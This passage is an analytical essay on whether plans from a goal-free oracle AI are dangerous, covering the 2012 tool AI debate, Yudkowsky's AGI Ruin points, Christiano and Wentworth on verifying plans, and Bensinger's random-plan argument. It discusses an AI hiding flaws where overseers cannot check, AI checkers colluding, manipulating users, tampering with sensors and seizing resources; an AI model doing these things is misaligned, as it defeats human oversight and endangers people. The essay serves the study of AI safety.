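# The danger of following an oracle's plans: the argument and three replies

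## Oracles, plans and how an answer can do harm

In research on AI safety, an oracle is an AI whose only outputs are answers to questions. Anything that happens afterwards happens because a person read an answer and acted on it. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a post by Steve on the discussion forum LessWrong, contrasts the oracle with an agent, which might also send emails or control actuators. In engineering, an actuator is the part of a machine that moves things, but writers on AI use the word for any means by which a system acts on the world directly, such as a robot arm, a network connection or a bank account.

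Narrow oracles already exist. A pocket calculator only answers questions, and it is better at arithmetic than any person. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists calculators as oracles that are already superhuman in one subject. The debate is about general oracles, which would outdo human experts on any question.

Oracles are attractive because accounts of AI catastrophe nearly always need the machine to do something, such as copy itself to other computers, move money or order materials from a laboratory. A system that can do none of this looks harmless however clever it is. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*, because making a superintelligent system safe whatever it is able to do had proved considerably harder than expected. They reviewed various methods of controlling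 an oracle and found that even this restricted system raises considerable difficulties.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had raised one of those difficulties earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He observed that people who propose an oracle tend to suppose it needs no goals, since it only answers questions. But a system that can answer very hard questions has to decide what to learn, which lines of thought to pursue and which of countless possible answers to return. Those decisions already amount to a powerful search for a small target. Yudkowsky then asked whether the oracle would consider the consequences of its answers, and whether it would care about them as its users do. A commenter under the essay wrote that an oracle has an obvious actuator, its advice. This stretches the word, because a person can decline advice,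 and "actuator" is more useful if it refers only to direct means of acting. Still, the commenter was right about the weak spot, since all the safety of an oracle has to come from what people do between reading the answer and acting on it.

### The tool AI debate of 2012

The best-known argument for an AI that only informs came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and a reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Nothing in the program would lead it to trick the driver.

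Karnofsky called such a system a tool, and used two short programs to show how it differs from an agent. Both programs first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then takes that action. The tool instead summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, its probable intermediate effects and other actions that score well. If programmers can write the two steps separately, as they can in nearly all present software, they can choose whether the program acts or reports. Karnofsky thought that a general AI in "tool mode" would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, and might even help people work out how to build a safe agent.

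He also answered some obvious worries. A tool that lacked data would recommend that people collect it, rather than collecting it itself. Programmers who used a tool to design a better tool could stop the process after a set number of rounds.

Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from an oracle. By "oracle" he meant the kind of system the Singularity Institute discussed, an agent with its own goals that its developers hope to keep confined. Under the broader definition given above, tool AI is an oracle because it only outputs answers. It differs from the kind Karnofsky had in mind in that it is meant to have no goals.

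Yudkowsky replied the same year. His main point, in Steve's summary, was that nobody knows how to build and operate a general oracle safely, any more than any other general AI. Much of the trouble is in Karnofsky's second step, the summary, which looks harmless. If the program chooses what to report by how good the result will be, it will choose a false report that leads the user to a high-scoring result over a true one that does not. A system may also represent the world in terms that match none of its users' concepts, which makes a faithful summary hard to write. This difficulty is easy to miss in Google Maps because the program is simple. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. That entry blended 107 algorithms, and it was much harder to find out why it made a particular prediction. Karnofsky answered that these problems sounded difficult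 in the abstract but that ordinary software developers had repeatedly overcome them.

*Tools versus agents* gives an extreme example of the summary problem. Suppose the tool's programmers define a good summary as one that people in the future would agree was good. The top-ranked plan might then be to kill everyone, with the summary "cure all humans", because no one would be left to disagree.

Karnofsky was right that a program with no instruction to execute anything will execute nothing. But the map example is a weaker guide to long, complex answers. A driver knows what a left turn does, can see that a bridge is closed, and needs the route only for the next half hour. Nobody would have the same grasp of a thousand-step plan that draws on science unknown to its readers. If the program has no "execute" step, people carry out the plan instead, and how much safer this is depends on how well they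 can judge what they are about to do.

### Facts, forecasts and plans

Answers differ in how they lead to action. The answer to "What is the melting point of tungsten?" is a fact. The answer to "How many people in Chile will catch influenza next winter?" is a forecast. The answer to "How can we rid the world of malaria by 2040?" is a plan, meaning an output that describes what people should do to reach a stated result.

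Facts can be dangerous, as the recipe for a nerve agent is, but the reader still has to work out how to use them. A forecast can do harm by making itself true. If a trusted oracle forecasts that a bank will fail by Friday, depositors will withdraw their money and the bank will fail; had it forecast that the bank would survive, the bank might have survived. Either forecast comes true if published, so the oracle in effect chooses between them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a goal-free system called Scientist AI, discusses this problem of self-fulfilling predictions. Its partial remedy is to ask what would happen if the answer had no influence on the world. This works tolerably for a forecast but does little for a plan, because people ask for a plan in order to carry it out, and they need to know what will happen when they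 do.

A plan, then, is an answer whose content is the reader's future actions. The wording of a question doesn't reliably show whether its answer will be a plan. "What is the shortest series of steps that would end malaria?" is phrased as a question of fact, but the answer would be a plan. The reports from Karnofsky's tool are also plans, even when the plan is only to take the second exit, because the tool's first step is to find the action that maximises P.

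### Harm with and without bad intent

The oldest worry about oracles is that an oracle has aims of its own and steers its readers towards them. The aims need not be sinister. Bengio and colleagues consider an oracle that maximises the long-run accuracy of its predictions. Such an oracle would have reason to give answers that make the world more predictable, because accuracy would then be easier to achieve. Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, adds that an oracle might manipulate people into asking it easy, useless questions. In cases like these the oracle chooses its answers to serve its own aims without its readers knowing, and the remedy, if there is one, is to build an oracle that has no such aims or to find out whether it has them.

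Even a perfectly honest oracle can do harm if the reader has bad aims, as a tyrant or terrorist would. Gwern notes that boxing an oracle successfully does not prevent misuse. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay imagined somebody asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that would work. The problem is who gets to ask and which questions the system should refuse, and it resembles problems people already have with other kinds of dangerous knowledge.

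In the remaining case, nobody means any harm. The oracle has no aims, its owner is decent, and the plan does what the owner asked for, but it also does harm that no one foresaw. There are small examples in ordinary technology. Around 1930, chemists in the refrigeration industry introduced chlorofluorocarbons because the older refrigerants were poisonous or flammable. The new gases were neither, and they cooled food very well. Two other chemists worked out only in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Nobody had lied about the plan to use them, and it had achieved its purpose.

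Eli, another forum contributor, ran into this case while trying to design a safe planning oracle. In Eli's sketch, a user asks for something like a cure for cancer. The system generates many plans, simulates how each would play out, and ranks them by a model of what the user would like. It then explains the best ones in simple language and points out whatever the user is most likely to object to. Eli concedes that people might still choose a plan whose consequences all look good but which is morally catastrophic in a way they couldn't recognise. Eli rightly adds that humanity already runs this risk. The question is whether plans from a very capable oracle would make it much greater.

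Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, argue that they would. Their argument is about this last case, and it is meant to hold even if the oracle has no aims and is given only to people with good aims.

### Why ask for so strong a plan

A cautious owner could avoid the whole difficulty by asking only for small things, but a safe oracle in one laboratory doesn't stop other laboratories from building agents. Agents are more convenient than oracles because they do the work as well as describing it, and Bengio and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on building them. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes companies' demand for AI "employees" that can act independently in every way a human employee can. One of the 2008 commenters had already argued that whoever insists on an AI that only gives advice will probably be overrun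 by an army of robots belonging to someone who did not.

Yudkowsky made the same point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in 2022, when he wrote that a sponge is perfectly safe but building one does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He expected that within about two years of the first developer being able to build an AI that could destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. On that view, the most important question the owner of the first safe oracle can ask it is how to stop the other developers.

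Yudkowsky calls an answer to that question a pivotal act, meaning one large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes an earlier, wider definition, under which a pivotal act is one that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later", and warns readers against stretching the term to cover things that are merely helpful. Both definitions exclude a good safety paper or a well-attended conference. Yudkowsky holds that any act that qualifies will need an AI powerful enough to be dangerous, because if people could do it without one, they could do it now.

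Others doubt that anyone should be looking for a pivotal act. Karnofsky considered the possibility that some programmers would release an agent to seize power, and thought the proper response was security measures to stop them. Some people in AI safety object that a laboratory which plans to shut down its competitors by force does damage simply by planning it. Bengio and colleagues, however, point out that regulations and treaties can reduce the danger of a rogue system but cannot remove it, and they think humanity may one day need a safe superintelligent agent for its defence. This disagreement affects how likely an oracle's owner is to ask for a pivotal act, but not what would happen if the owner asked and then followed the answer. A plan to end ageing might be just as far beyond its readers as a plan for a pivotal act, but the pivotal act is the hard case because the oracle's owner cannot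 settle for something weaker.

Instrumental convergence is the usual reason for expecting the unforeseen effects of a strong plan to be bad. It is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek many of the same means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives self-preservation as an example. An agent can do more for its goal, whatever that goal is, if it continues to exist, so it has reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. Resources are useful in the same way. An agent can have these reasons without having any urge or instinct. Bostrom remarks that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, and hardly anyone feels a drive to do it.

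Bostrom stated the thesis for agents, and an oracle without aims is not an agent. The argument about oracles depends heavily on a similar but separate claim about plans, that most plans for reaching a very hard goal involve seizing resources and disabling anyone who might interfere.

The argument is that an oracle can stop every rival AI project only by giving people a plan they could not have devised themselves. Because they could not have devised it, they cannot foresee everything that following it will do. The plan is therefore dangerous even if the oracle has no actuators, because people will carry it out.

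The middle sentence is the hardest part of the argument to defend. People build dams and approve vaccines without foreseeing everything that will follow, so the argument holds only if the unforeseen effects of an oracle's plan are both likely and disastrous. Three replies propose ways to avoid such effects. The owner can refuse to act until the oracle has explained why the plan works and what else it will do. The owner can accept only conservative plans, which achieve less. Or the owner can estimate the probability that each plan will cause harm and reject any plan above a set limit.

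## A plan to destroy the world's AI chips

Yudkowsky's fullest case that people cannot foresee a strong plan's effects is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points he posted in June 2022. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that two months earlier Yudkowsky had announced, supposedly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

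The list gives burning all GPUs (graphics processing units) as an example of an act large enough to stop every rival developer. Companies train and run most large AI models on these chips. Without them, nearly all work on advanced AI would stop until factories made more.

### A yardstick for power

Yudkowsky offers burning GPUs as "a mild overestimate" of the power it would take to keep other developers from destroying the world within months or a few years. He does not want anyone to do it. He chose an overestimate deliberately, because if nothing easier would work, he could hardly deny that he was recommending it. He also thinks it would be a bad choice technically. He imagines an AI that designs molecular-sized machines to hunt down chips wherever they are. Those machines would have to work in a very complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align.

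Yudkowsky uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe. He asks how each one would work on an AI that could shut down every GPU in the world. Many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, he writes, because the AI they describe either cannot do anything so powerful or would no longer be easy to align.

An oracle cannot release machines, so its output would be a document. It might run to several hundred pages and contain the design of a molecular machine that can copy itself, instructions for building the first one in a laboratory, and a list of places to release it. Assuming people could follow the instructions, they would want to know at least four things before starting: that the machine copies itself, that it finds and ruins GPUs, that it leaves everything else alone, and that it eventually stops. A laboratory could test the first two. The other two are claims about every place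 on Earth the machine might drift into, and laboratory tests cover very few of those.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky wrote points 28, 29, 30 and 36 as separate complaints, and they were never meant as a proof. Put in order, they make this argument:

1. The AI searches through options that people do not consider, and people cannot work out all the consequences of its output in their heads (point 28).
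2. The output takes effect by way of the real world, which is huge and which people only partly know (point 29).
3. If the output is a pivotal act that people could not already perform, the AI has worked out something about the world that they do not know. At the very least, it knows that this series of actions leads to the result they want (point 30).
4. People who see a design in full may still not understand why it works, because it may exploit laws of nature they do not know (point 36).
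5. Therefore no output is both strong enough to save the world and open to the kind of check that would let people use it safely afterwards (point 30 again).

Premises 1 and 2 are true, but they prove little on their own, so the argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. Nobody can follow all the positions that a chess program examines, and this does no harm. Every human plan, even one to open a bakery, also takes effect in a world that people only partly understand.

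Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated all 43 points in 2022. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists points 28 and 36 among those that drew the most agreement. One member agreed strongly with point 29, especially for consequences that are hard to observe or trace to a cause. Another mostly agreed but thought people might be able to evaluate the AI's reasoning instead of the consequences. Point 30 was among the most controversial. One member rejected it because they thought checking a plan is easier than finding one, and another because they objected to the whole idea of a pivotal act.

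Eight colleagues are a small sample, and they often accepted a point while doubting that it made AI much more dangerous. But researchers who know the subject well can evidently accept most of the premises and reject the conclusion, which suggests that the argument is missing a step between them.

### An air conditioner in the thirteenth century

Yudkowsky illustrates premise 4 with an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could study every pipe in its design and still not predict that the air would come out cold, or understand why. An air conditioner works because a liquid absorbs heat when it evaporates, and because compressing the vapour makes it hot enough to give off that heat outdoors. Medieval readers would not know the second fact or how to combine it with the first.

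*AGI Ruin* uses the example to argue that people understand the human brain about as badly as a medieval reader understood heat. Yudkowsky mentions optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs of how oddly the brain can behave. An AI that understood brains much better might therefore influence its operators in ways they would not recognise even while looking at them. This matters for oracles because somebody has to read their answers.

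The air conditioner is a less convincing analogy for checking a plan. The medieval reader cannot say why it works, but can build one and feel whether the air comes out cold. That test would not reveal that a chlorofluorocarbon refrigerant harms the ozone layer, but the chemists who introduced those gases missed the harm too, even though they understood why the air came out cold. Premise 4 is about knowing why a design works, while the safety of a plan depends mostly on knowing what else it will do.

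### What the oracle knew and what its readers can check

Few people could say offhand which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051. The answer is 83 and 97, which anyone who remembers long multiplication can confirm in a minute. Readers can therefore check the answer even if they needed someone else to supply it.

So the step from premise 3 to the conclusion is not yet justified. The AI knows that a certain series of actions leads to the world people want. When it outputs the series, people have it too. They then need to confirm that it does what they want and nothing terrible besides, and they may already know enough to do that. To reach the conclusion, Yudkowsky needs a further premise, either that the harmful effects also depend on facts readers still lack after reading the plan, or that the plan's author is trying to fool them.

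Two differences between the chip plan and the sum do support Yudkowsky's argument. First, a wrong answer to 83 times 97 does no harm, but nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs because, as he remarks elsewhere in the list, other people will notice. Second, the sum has only one property worth checking, while a self-copying machine has a great many.

His wording weakens his argument, though. He argues that because people could not work out *all* the results of the plan, they could not use it *safely*. But people never know all the results of anything they do. A city doesn't need to know who will meet on a bridge before building it. The readers of an oracle's plan need only rule out disasters, which is easier than foreseeing everything but may still be too hard for them.

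Premise 3 also has a weakness, since people may be unable to do something now only because they lack time or workers, not knowledge. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) points out that AI systems have great advantages in speed and cost, and may transform the world well before they understand much of it better than people do. He also thinks it quite possible that AI systems will build up scientific knowledge by a process that human scientists would recognise. A plan from such a system might amount to ten thousand years of ordinary work that people could have done themselves. It would be tedious to check, but it need not rely on any law of nature unknown to its readers.

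### An author who wants to fool its readers

Yudkowsky ends point 30 by comparing the oracle's plan to one written by an unaligned human who is as clever as the reader and is trying to fool them. He says nobody could guarantee that such a plan was safe. This is plausible, but the comparison assumes an author with bad intentions, and the argument about oracles is supposed to hold even if the oracle has none.

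Suppose the chip plan contains one fatal flaw, and its readers can thoroughly inspect 99% of the plan. If the flaw is an honest mistake, equally likely to be anywhere, they will miss it one time in a hundred. A hostile author who knows which 1% they cannot inspect will put the flaw there, and they will miss it every time. Such an author could, for instance, give the molecular machine a second function that begins only under conditions the laboratory never reproduces.

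Having a second AI check the plan might help, but Yudkowsky expects hostile systems to make deals. In his example, one AI designs a molecular machine and another checks it. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. Christiano replies that serious proposals do not depend on what the AI systems have an incentive to do. Developers would train many systems and keep one that raises compelling objections to other systems' plans. In any case, the deal requires both systems to want something, so it gives no reason to distrust a checker with no aims.

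In practice, the way developers train AI blurs the line between the two kinds of author. Both Yudkowsky and Christiano warn that a system trained on people's judgements will also learn their mistakes. If readers regularly overlook a certain kind of danger, they will give high marks to plans that contain it, and the system will produce more of them. The plans' flaws still collect where readers don't look, even though the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. An oracle trained to write plans that people approve of is therefore closer to the hostile author than its lack of aims would suggest.

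### Christiano and Wentworth on checking and finding

Christiano's main reply to point 30 is that it is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He writes that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation" in virtually every domain. When a reader of the post asked for examples, he named several fields more or less at random and said that he had personal experience of only a few. He said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to have one, and that it is far easier to see that general relativity explains the known observations than to invent it. He also mentioned GPUs, since testing whether somebody has built a good one is much easier than building it.

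These examples are good evidence that people can check some things they could not have found themselves. They are weaker evidence about the chip plan, because most of them allow experiments or long scrutiny by many people. Christiano called the GPU case completely clear if the checker can run experiments on the chip. He was almost as sure about checking a bare design, but said he had less first-hand experience with it. A plan that people can carry out only once is more like the bare design.

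Christiano also concedes the missing premise for some cases. In a footnote he lists difficulties he considers at least as serious as Yudkowsky's. One is that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on by exploiting facts they have never heard of, so that they could not recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time. Another is that many bad actions have no noticeable consequences for years. He adds that his hopes for alignment don't depend mainly on people being able to check such plans.

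John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that checking often fails even in ordinary cases. His favourite example is also an air conditioner. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, he looked at a portable single-hose unit that was apparently the top-rated new model on Amazon. It had 4.7 stars, and only 4 of its 104 reviews gave it one star. In *Preregistration*, he explains its flaw. A portable unit has to send heat out of the window, and a well-designed one has two hoses, so that it can draw in outdoor air, heat it and blow it out again. The single-hose unit blows out air from the room instead, which lowers the pressure indoors and draws in hot outdoor air through the gaps around doors and windows.

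The designers were not trying to harm anyone, and the physics is in school textbooks. Buyers felt cool air coming from the machine and gave it five stars. They had every fact they needed but did not know which question to ask. This is a third way for a check to fail, besides unknown facts and a hostile author, and Yudkowsky's points barely address it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) extends the claim to most of the things in his house, such as his keyboard, desk and refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find a fault that he had never noticed and that was worth paying to fix. For example, a badly placed screen makes his neck sore, but only hours later, and it takes him some thought to find the cause. This example is harder to dispute than that of single-hose air conditioners, since Christiano has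 argued with him at length about how bad those are.

Several readers objected that Wentworth had changed the subject. Christiano claims that checking is easier than finding, and a house full of mildly disappointing goods does not refute that. Wentworth would find it harder to design a better refrigerator from scratch than to notice the faults in the one he has. People also live far better by buying things they cannot fully check than they would by making everything themselves.

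The objection is fair, but for the chip plan it helps Christiano less than it seems to. A plan can be a million times easier to check than to find and still be too hard to check. Wentworth replied to his critics that a single property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. A chair that passes nine checks and fails the tenth might cause a backache, but a self-copying machine that destroys GPUs and leaves animals alone would still threaten people's survival if it never stopped.

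Wentworth also gives an example in which finding a solution is easier than checking one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* uses the problem of finding computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually finish instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a single line is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Wentworth suspects that people believe checking is easier because they are thinking of the problems computer scientists call NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. The belief is reasonable for those problems, but it is also close to being true by definition.

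A decent reply here, too, is that readers only need to judge the plan in front of them, so they don't need a method that works for every possible plan. If they can't tell whether it is safe, they can reject it and ask for a simpler one. This works well if the oracle is honest and has plenty of alternatives, but less well if the plan's author is looking for borderline cases that readers will accept by mistake, or if every plan strong enough for the job is hard to judge. Checking that the molecular machine will stop in every environment it meets looks uncomfortably like the halting problem, though a designer who cared about this could keep the machine simple enough for people to be sure it will stop.

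More recent writing on AI capabilities partly supports both men. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei writes that "asymmetry of verification is everywhere." Wei expects AI to become much stronger at tasks whose results somebody can verify, because those are much easier for it to solve. This supports Christiano's view that such tasks are common. But it also suggests that an oracle will be best at the parts of a plan that people can test, such as getting the machine to destroy a GPU on the bench. Developers would have much less to train it on for making sure the machine leaves everything else alone.

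### Why danger should begin at this level

A forum post had argued that an AI able to cure cancer would probably be dangerous. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated alignment with Yudkowsky at length in 2021, suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, in roughly increasing order of difficulty, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. In between were writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the United States. The argument clearly fails for chess, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. For the sake of discussion, he granted that it works for the galaxy. Since the wording of the argument is the same each time, he asked what makes the tasks in the middle dangerous, a question that has never been fully answered.

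One reader replied to Ngo that a task's danger depends on both how hard it is and how entangled it is with the real world. A proof is hard but isolated, while a company has to deal with customers, rivals and the law. Ngo found this sensible but still wanted to know why the line should fall at one level of trickiness rather than at half or ten times that level.

Ngo's question was about the AI that does the task, but it applies equally to the plan. Let *d* be the difficulty of the hardest plan people can devise by themselves, *c* that of the hardest plan they can check well enough to use safely, and *s* that of the easiest plan that would stop every rival AI project. A single scale of difficulty shows where the disagreement lies, but it is a simplification, since the proof of a theorem may be harder to find than a business plan and easier to check.

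Yudkowsky's point that people would already have acted if they could supports the claim that *s* is greater than *d*, but his conclusion requires *s* to be greater than *c*. The two claims are equivalent only if people can check nothing beyond what they could have devised, and Christiano's examples show that in many fields they can check a good deal more. Wentworth's examples show that for some plans *c* is lower than people suppose. Neither set of examples shows where *s* lies. If it is between *d* and *c*, an oracle could supply the kind of plan its owner hopes for, one that people could not find but can check.

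The choice of example matters here because Yudkowsky calls burning all GPUs an overestimate of what is necessary, which puts its difficulty somewhat above *s*. The overestimate does no harm when he uses the example to show that a weak AI won't be enough. But if he uses it to show that nobody could check the necessary plan, he may have picked a plan above *c* when an easier one below *c* would have worked.

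Yudkowsky's critics think easier pivotal acts exist. Members of the DeepMind team suggested using AI to devise better regulation, explain the risks convincingly or speed up alignment research. Christiano adds that no single act needs to be pivotal. Officials can read regulations and, if necessary, repeal them. But a plan to get laws passed works by persuading people, and Yudkowsky was talking about the human mind when he brought up the air conditioner. Officials might understand the whole bill without knowing why the campaign for it was working so well.

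Yudkowsky himself has moved towards laws and treaties. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, and they want governments to halt its development. People who share that view have since drafted an international agreement to ban the most dangerous AI research and verify that countries comply, though they admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. Such an agreement would achieve much of what burning the chips would, without requiring any unknown science. If it is technically sufficient, as its drafters believe, then at least one way to stop every rival is already known, but governments have not agreed to use it.

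The book has not settled the dispute. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum post by joshc, draws on Christiano and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to argue that an AI takeover is plausible but that Yudkowsky's case for putting it above 98% fails. That figure is for AI in general, and the argument that an oracle's plans are dangerous has extra steps. If three independent steps each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 73%.

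A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an April 2026 post by the forum user lc, gave the best recent defence of point 30, despite being rather sceptical of it. The commenter wrote that people could probably understand the design of the molecular machines that burn GPUs in principle, but might need months or years to be sure that the machines would attack only GPUs and not, say, people or the AI's off-switch. They might not have that long. *c* therefore depends on the time available. Readers could check a much harder plan in ten years than in six months, and Yudkowsky expects rivals to catch up within about two years. This version of the argument requires neither a hostile author nor unknown laws of nature, and it is more plausible than the original. It also relies on a forecast about the speed of the race, which might be wrong.

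Even with plenty of time, *c* would not be a sharp cutoff, since readers would catch some harmful plans of a given difficulty and miss others. Suppose an honest oracle offers 1,000 plans, all of which would stop every rival. Of these, 900 have a fatal side effect that readers can see, 90 have one they cannot see, and 10 are safe. Readers who reject every plan with a visible flaw catch ten out of every eleven bad plans, but 90 of the 100 plans that remain are fatal. Suppose instead that 900 plans are safe, 90 are visibly fatal, and 10 are fatal in a way readers cannot see. Readers then catch only nine out of ten bad plans, but about 99% of the plans that remain are safe. If nobody is trying to fool the readers, their safety depends less on how well they check than on what share of the plans that would work are harmful.

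## A randomly chosen plan for brain emulation

Rob Bensinger argued in 2023 that for a hard enough goal, nearly all the plans that would work are harmful. His example is fast whole-brain emulation, which nobody knows how to build. It is a computer simulation of a human brain that thinks as the original did, but faster.

Bensinger's thought experiment starts with every plan that anyone could write in an existing formal language, such as a programming language. Someone discards all the plans that would not produce a fast brain emulation, draws one of the rest at random, "weighted by length", and presses a button that carries it out. That person knows only that the plan will succeed. Bensinger expects that pressing the button would very probably kill everyone.

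He doesn't explain the weighting, but the usual convention is that each extra bit (a binary digit, 0 or 1) halves a plan's chance of being chosen, so a plan 10 bits longer than another is 1,024 times less likely. Some weighting is necessary because plans can be any length, which makes infinitely many of them, and they can't all be equally likely.

Bensinger gives three reasons. Brain emulation is so hard that success usually requires knowledge and technology that would be enough to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it involves gathering resources and removing threats. Finally, people are both a resource and a threat, because their bodies, food and air are material that could serve other purposes, and they might build a rival AI. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are harmless, but he thinks the vast majority are not. He concludes that the danger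 is "in the task itself" and not in some special feature of agents.

The second reason depends on discarding the plans that fail. If someone took a thousand half-finished plans and added "first, seize the power stations" to each, more of them would reach the goal, so steps like that should be common among the plans that succeed. This is plausible, but nobody can count the plans to check it.

### A time machine that makes paperclips

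Yudkowsky had spent years trying to describe dangerous planning that involves no mind. In a 2021 dialogue with Ngo, he recalled telling people to picture a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is more paperclips, as a malfunctioning time machine. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* explains that the machine checks how many paperclips the future would contain after each possible output, then produces the output that leads to the most. It has no wishes, and nobody can talk it into trading with people instead of turning them into paperclips. If killing its builders leads to more paperclips, it will produce an output that kills them. In the same series of conversations, Yudkowsky called this "a fact about reality, not a fact about paperclip maximizers".

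Ngo asked about an oracle, a system that writes plans for people to look at but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that if a superintelligence designs molecular machines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email. Ngo then suggested a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be noticeably safer, but pointed out that it would become the dangerous version, without any other change, if someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical problem.

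Yudkowsky took the same position in November 2021, when he and Rohin Shah discussed Shah's summary of the dialogue for the Alignment Newsletter. Shah described Yudkowsky's view as being that the plan itself is risky, even if no agent wanted its result. Yudkowsky disliked the talk of agents but agreed that having people carry out the plans is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world. If they are too weak for that, he added, the AI is "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning that it is safe but practically useless.

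Shah was more hopeful for several reasons, two of which apply to oracles. First, a plan has to be quite complicated before people can carry it out without noticing that it leads to an outcome they don't want, so there may be useful plans that are simpler than that. Second, powerful planning is frightening only when it is aimed at a bad goal, and Shah thought there was a real chance of getting a good enough goal without much extra work.

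Shah's point about goals shows a gap in the time machine story. The machine has no mind, but it does follow a rule for selecting outputs, which is to choose the one that leads to the most paperclips. If the rule were to choose the most paperclips among futures in which everyone is alive and well, the same mindless machine would be harmless, assuming somebody could define "alive and well". Yudkowsky had himself asked Ngo what criterion the planner would use to select the plans that people see.

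An older thought experiment of Yudkowsky's shows how much the sampling rule matters. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagines an Outcome Pump, which resets time repeatedly until a stated outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, is outside a burning building with their mother trapped inside, and asks the pump to get her far away from the building. The gas main explodes and throws her out. Readers later argued about whether this would happen. If the pump favours futures that were fairly likely anyway, the fire brigade might arrive five minutes early. If it favours futures that require moving as few particles as possible, it might cause an explosion or merely corrupt its own sensor. One reader remarked that the mistake in that case was building "a weirdly-sampling machine", and not really the wish.

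### An oracle asked to cure cancer

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), the forum user Raemon applied the idea to an oracle, paraphrasing a conversation with Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that might work acquire resources through consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their expected results. Consequentialism takes far fewer bits to describe than human values do, so Wentworth argues that most of these plans acquire resources in ways hostile to what people care about.

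As a simplified example, suppose a plan leaves people unharmed only if *k* independent yes-or-no questions, such as whether the air stays breathable, all have the right answer. If nothing in the plan addresses these questions and each is equally likely to be answered either way, one plan in 2^*k* is harmless. That is about one in a thousand for 10 questions and one in a billion for 30. Real questions are not independent, however, and a single instruction to leave people alone might settle many of them at once.

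Length also affects what sort of plan comes up. A full account of how to cure every cancer would be extremely long, while instructions for building a machine that searches for a cure and carries it out would be far shorter. A draw that favours short plans would therefore tend to give readers instructions for building a new agent with aims, even if the oracle has none.

Wentworth thinks people picture asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding that perhaps half are reasonable. Raemon suggests that a careful researcher would inspect the plans and discard the hostile ones. Raemon adds that even if people could recognise the hostile plans, they would have to read a lot of plans before reaching a good one. If one plan in a billion were safe and each took a minute to read, this would take about 1,900 years.

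Ngo wrote his list of tasks, from chess to taking over the galaxy, in reply to this post, and one reader thought the argument might hold even for chess. In the reader's example, an oracle searching for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster has to allow for the chance that its user will misplay the position or have a heart attack. So it might advise the user to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the user knows about an affair, and loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that more ruthless systems would do the task better, but said a system can do it very well without being ruthless. He was thinking of an oracle that picks a plan with a very good chance of winning, whereas the reader was thinking of one that picks the plan with the highest possible chance.

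### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, who did a PhD on where instrumental convergence comes from, raised an objection in January 2026 that focused on the selection rule. He was answering Zack Davis, who had remarked that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about AI psychology. Turner treated Bensinger's thought experiment as the fuller version of this claim. He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI works out what to do next, so even an oracle without goals has a psychology.

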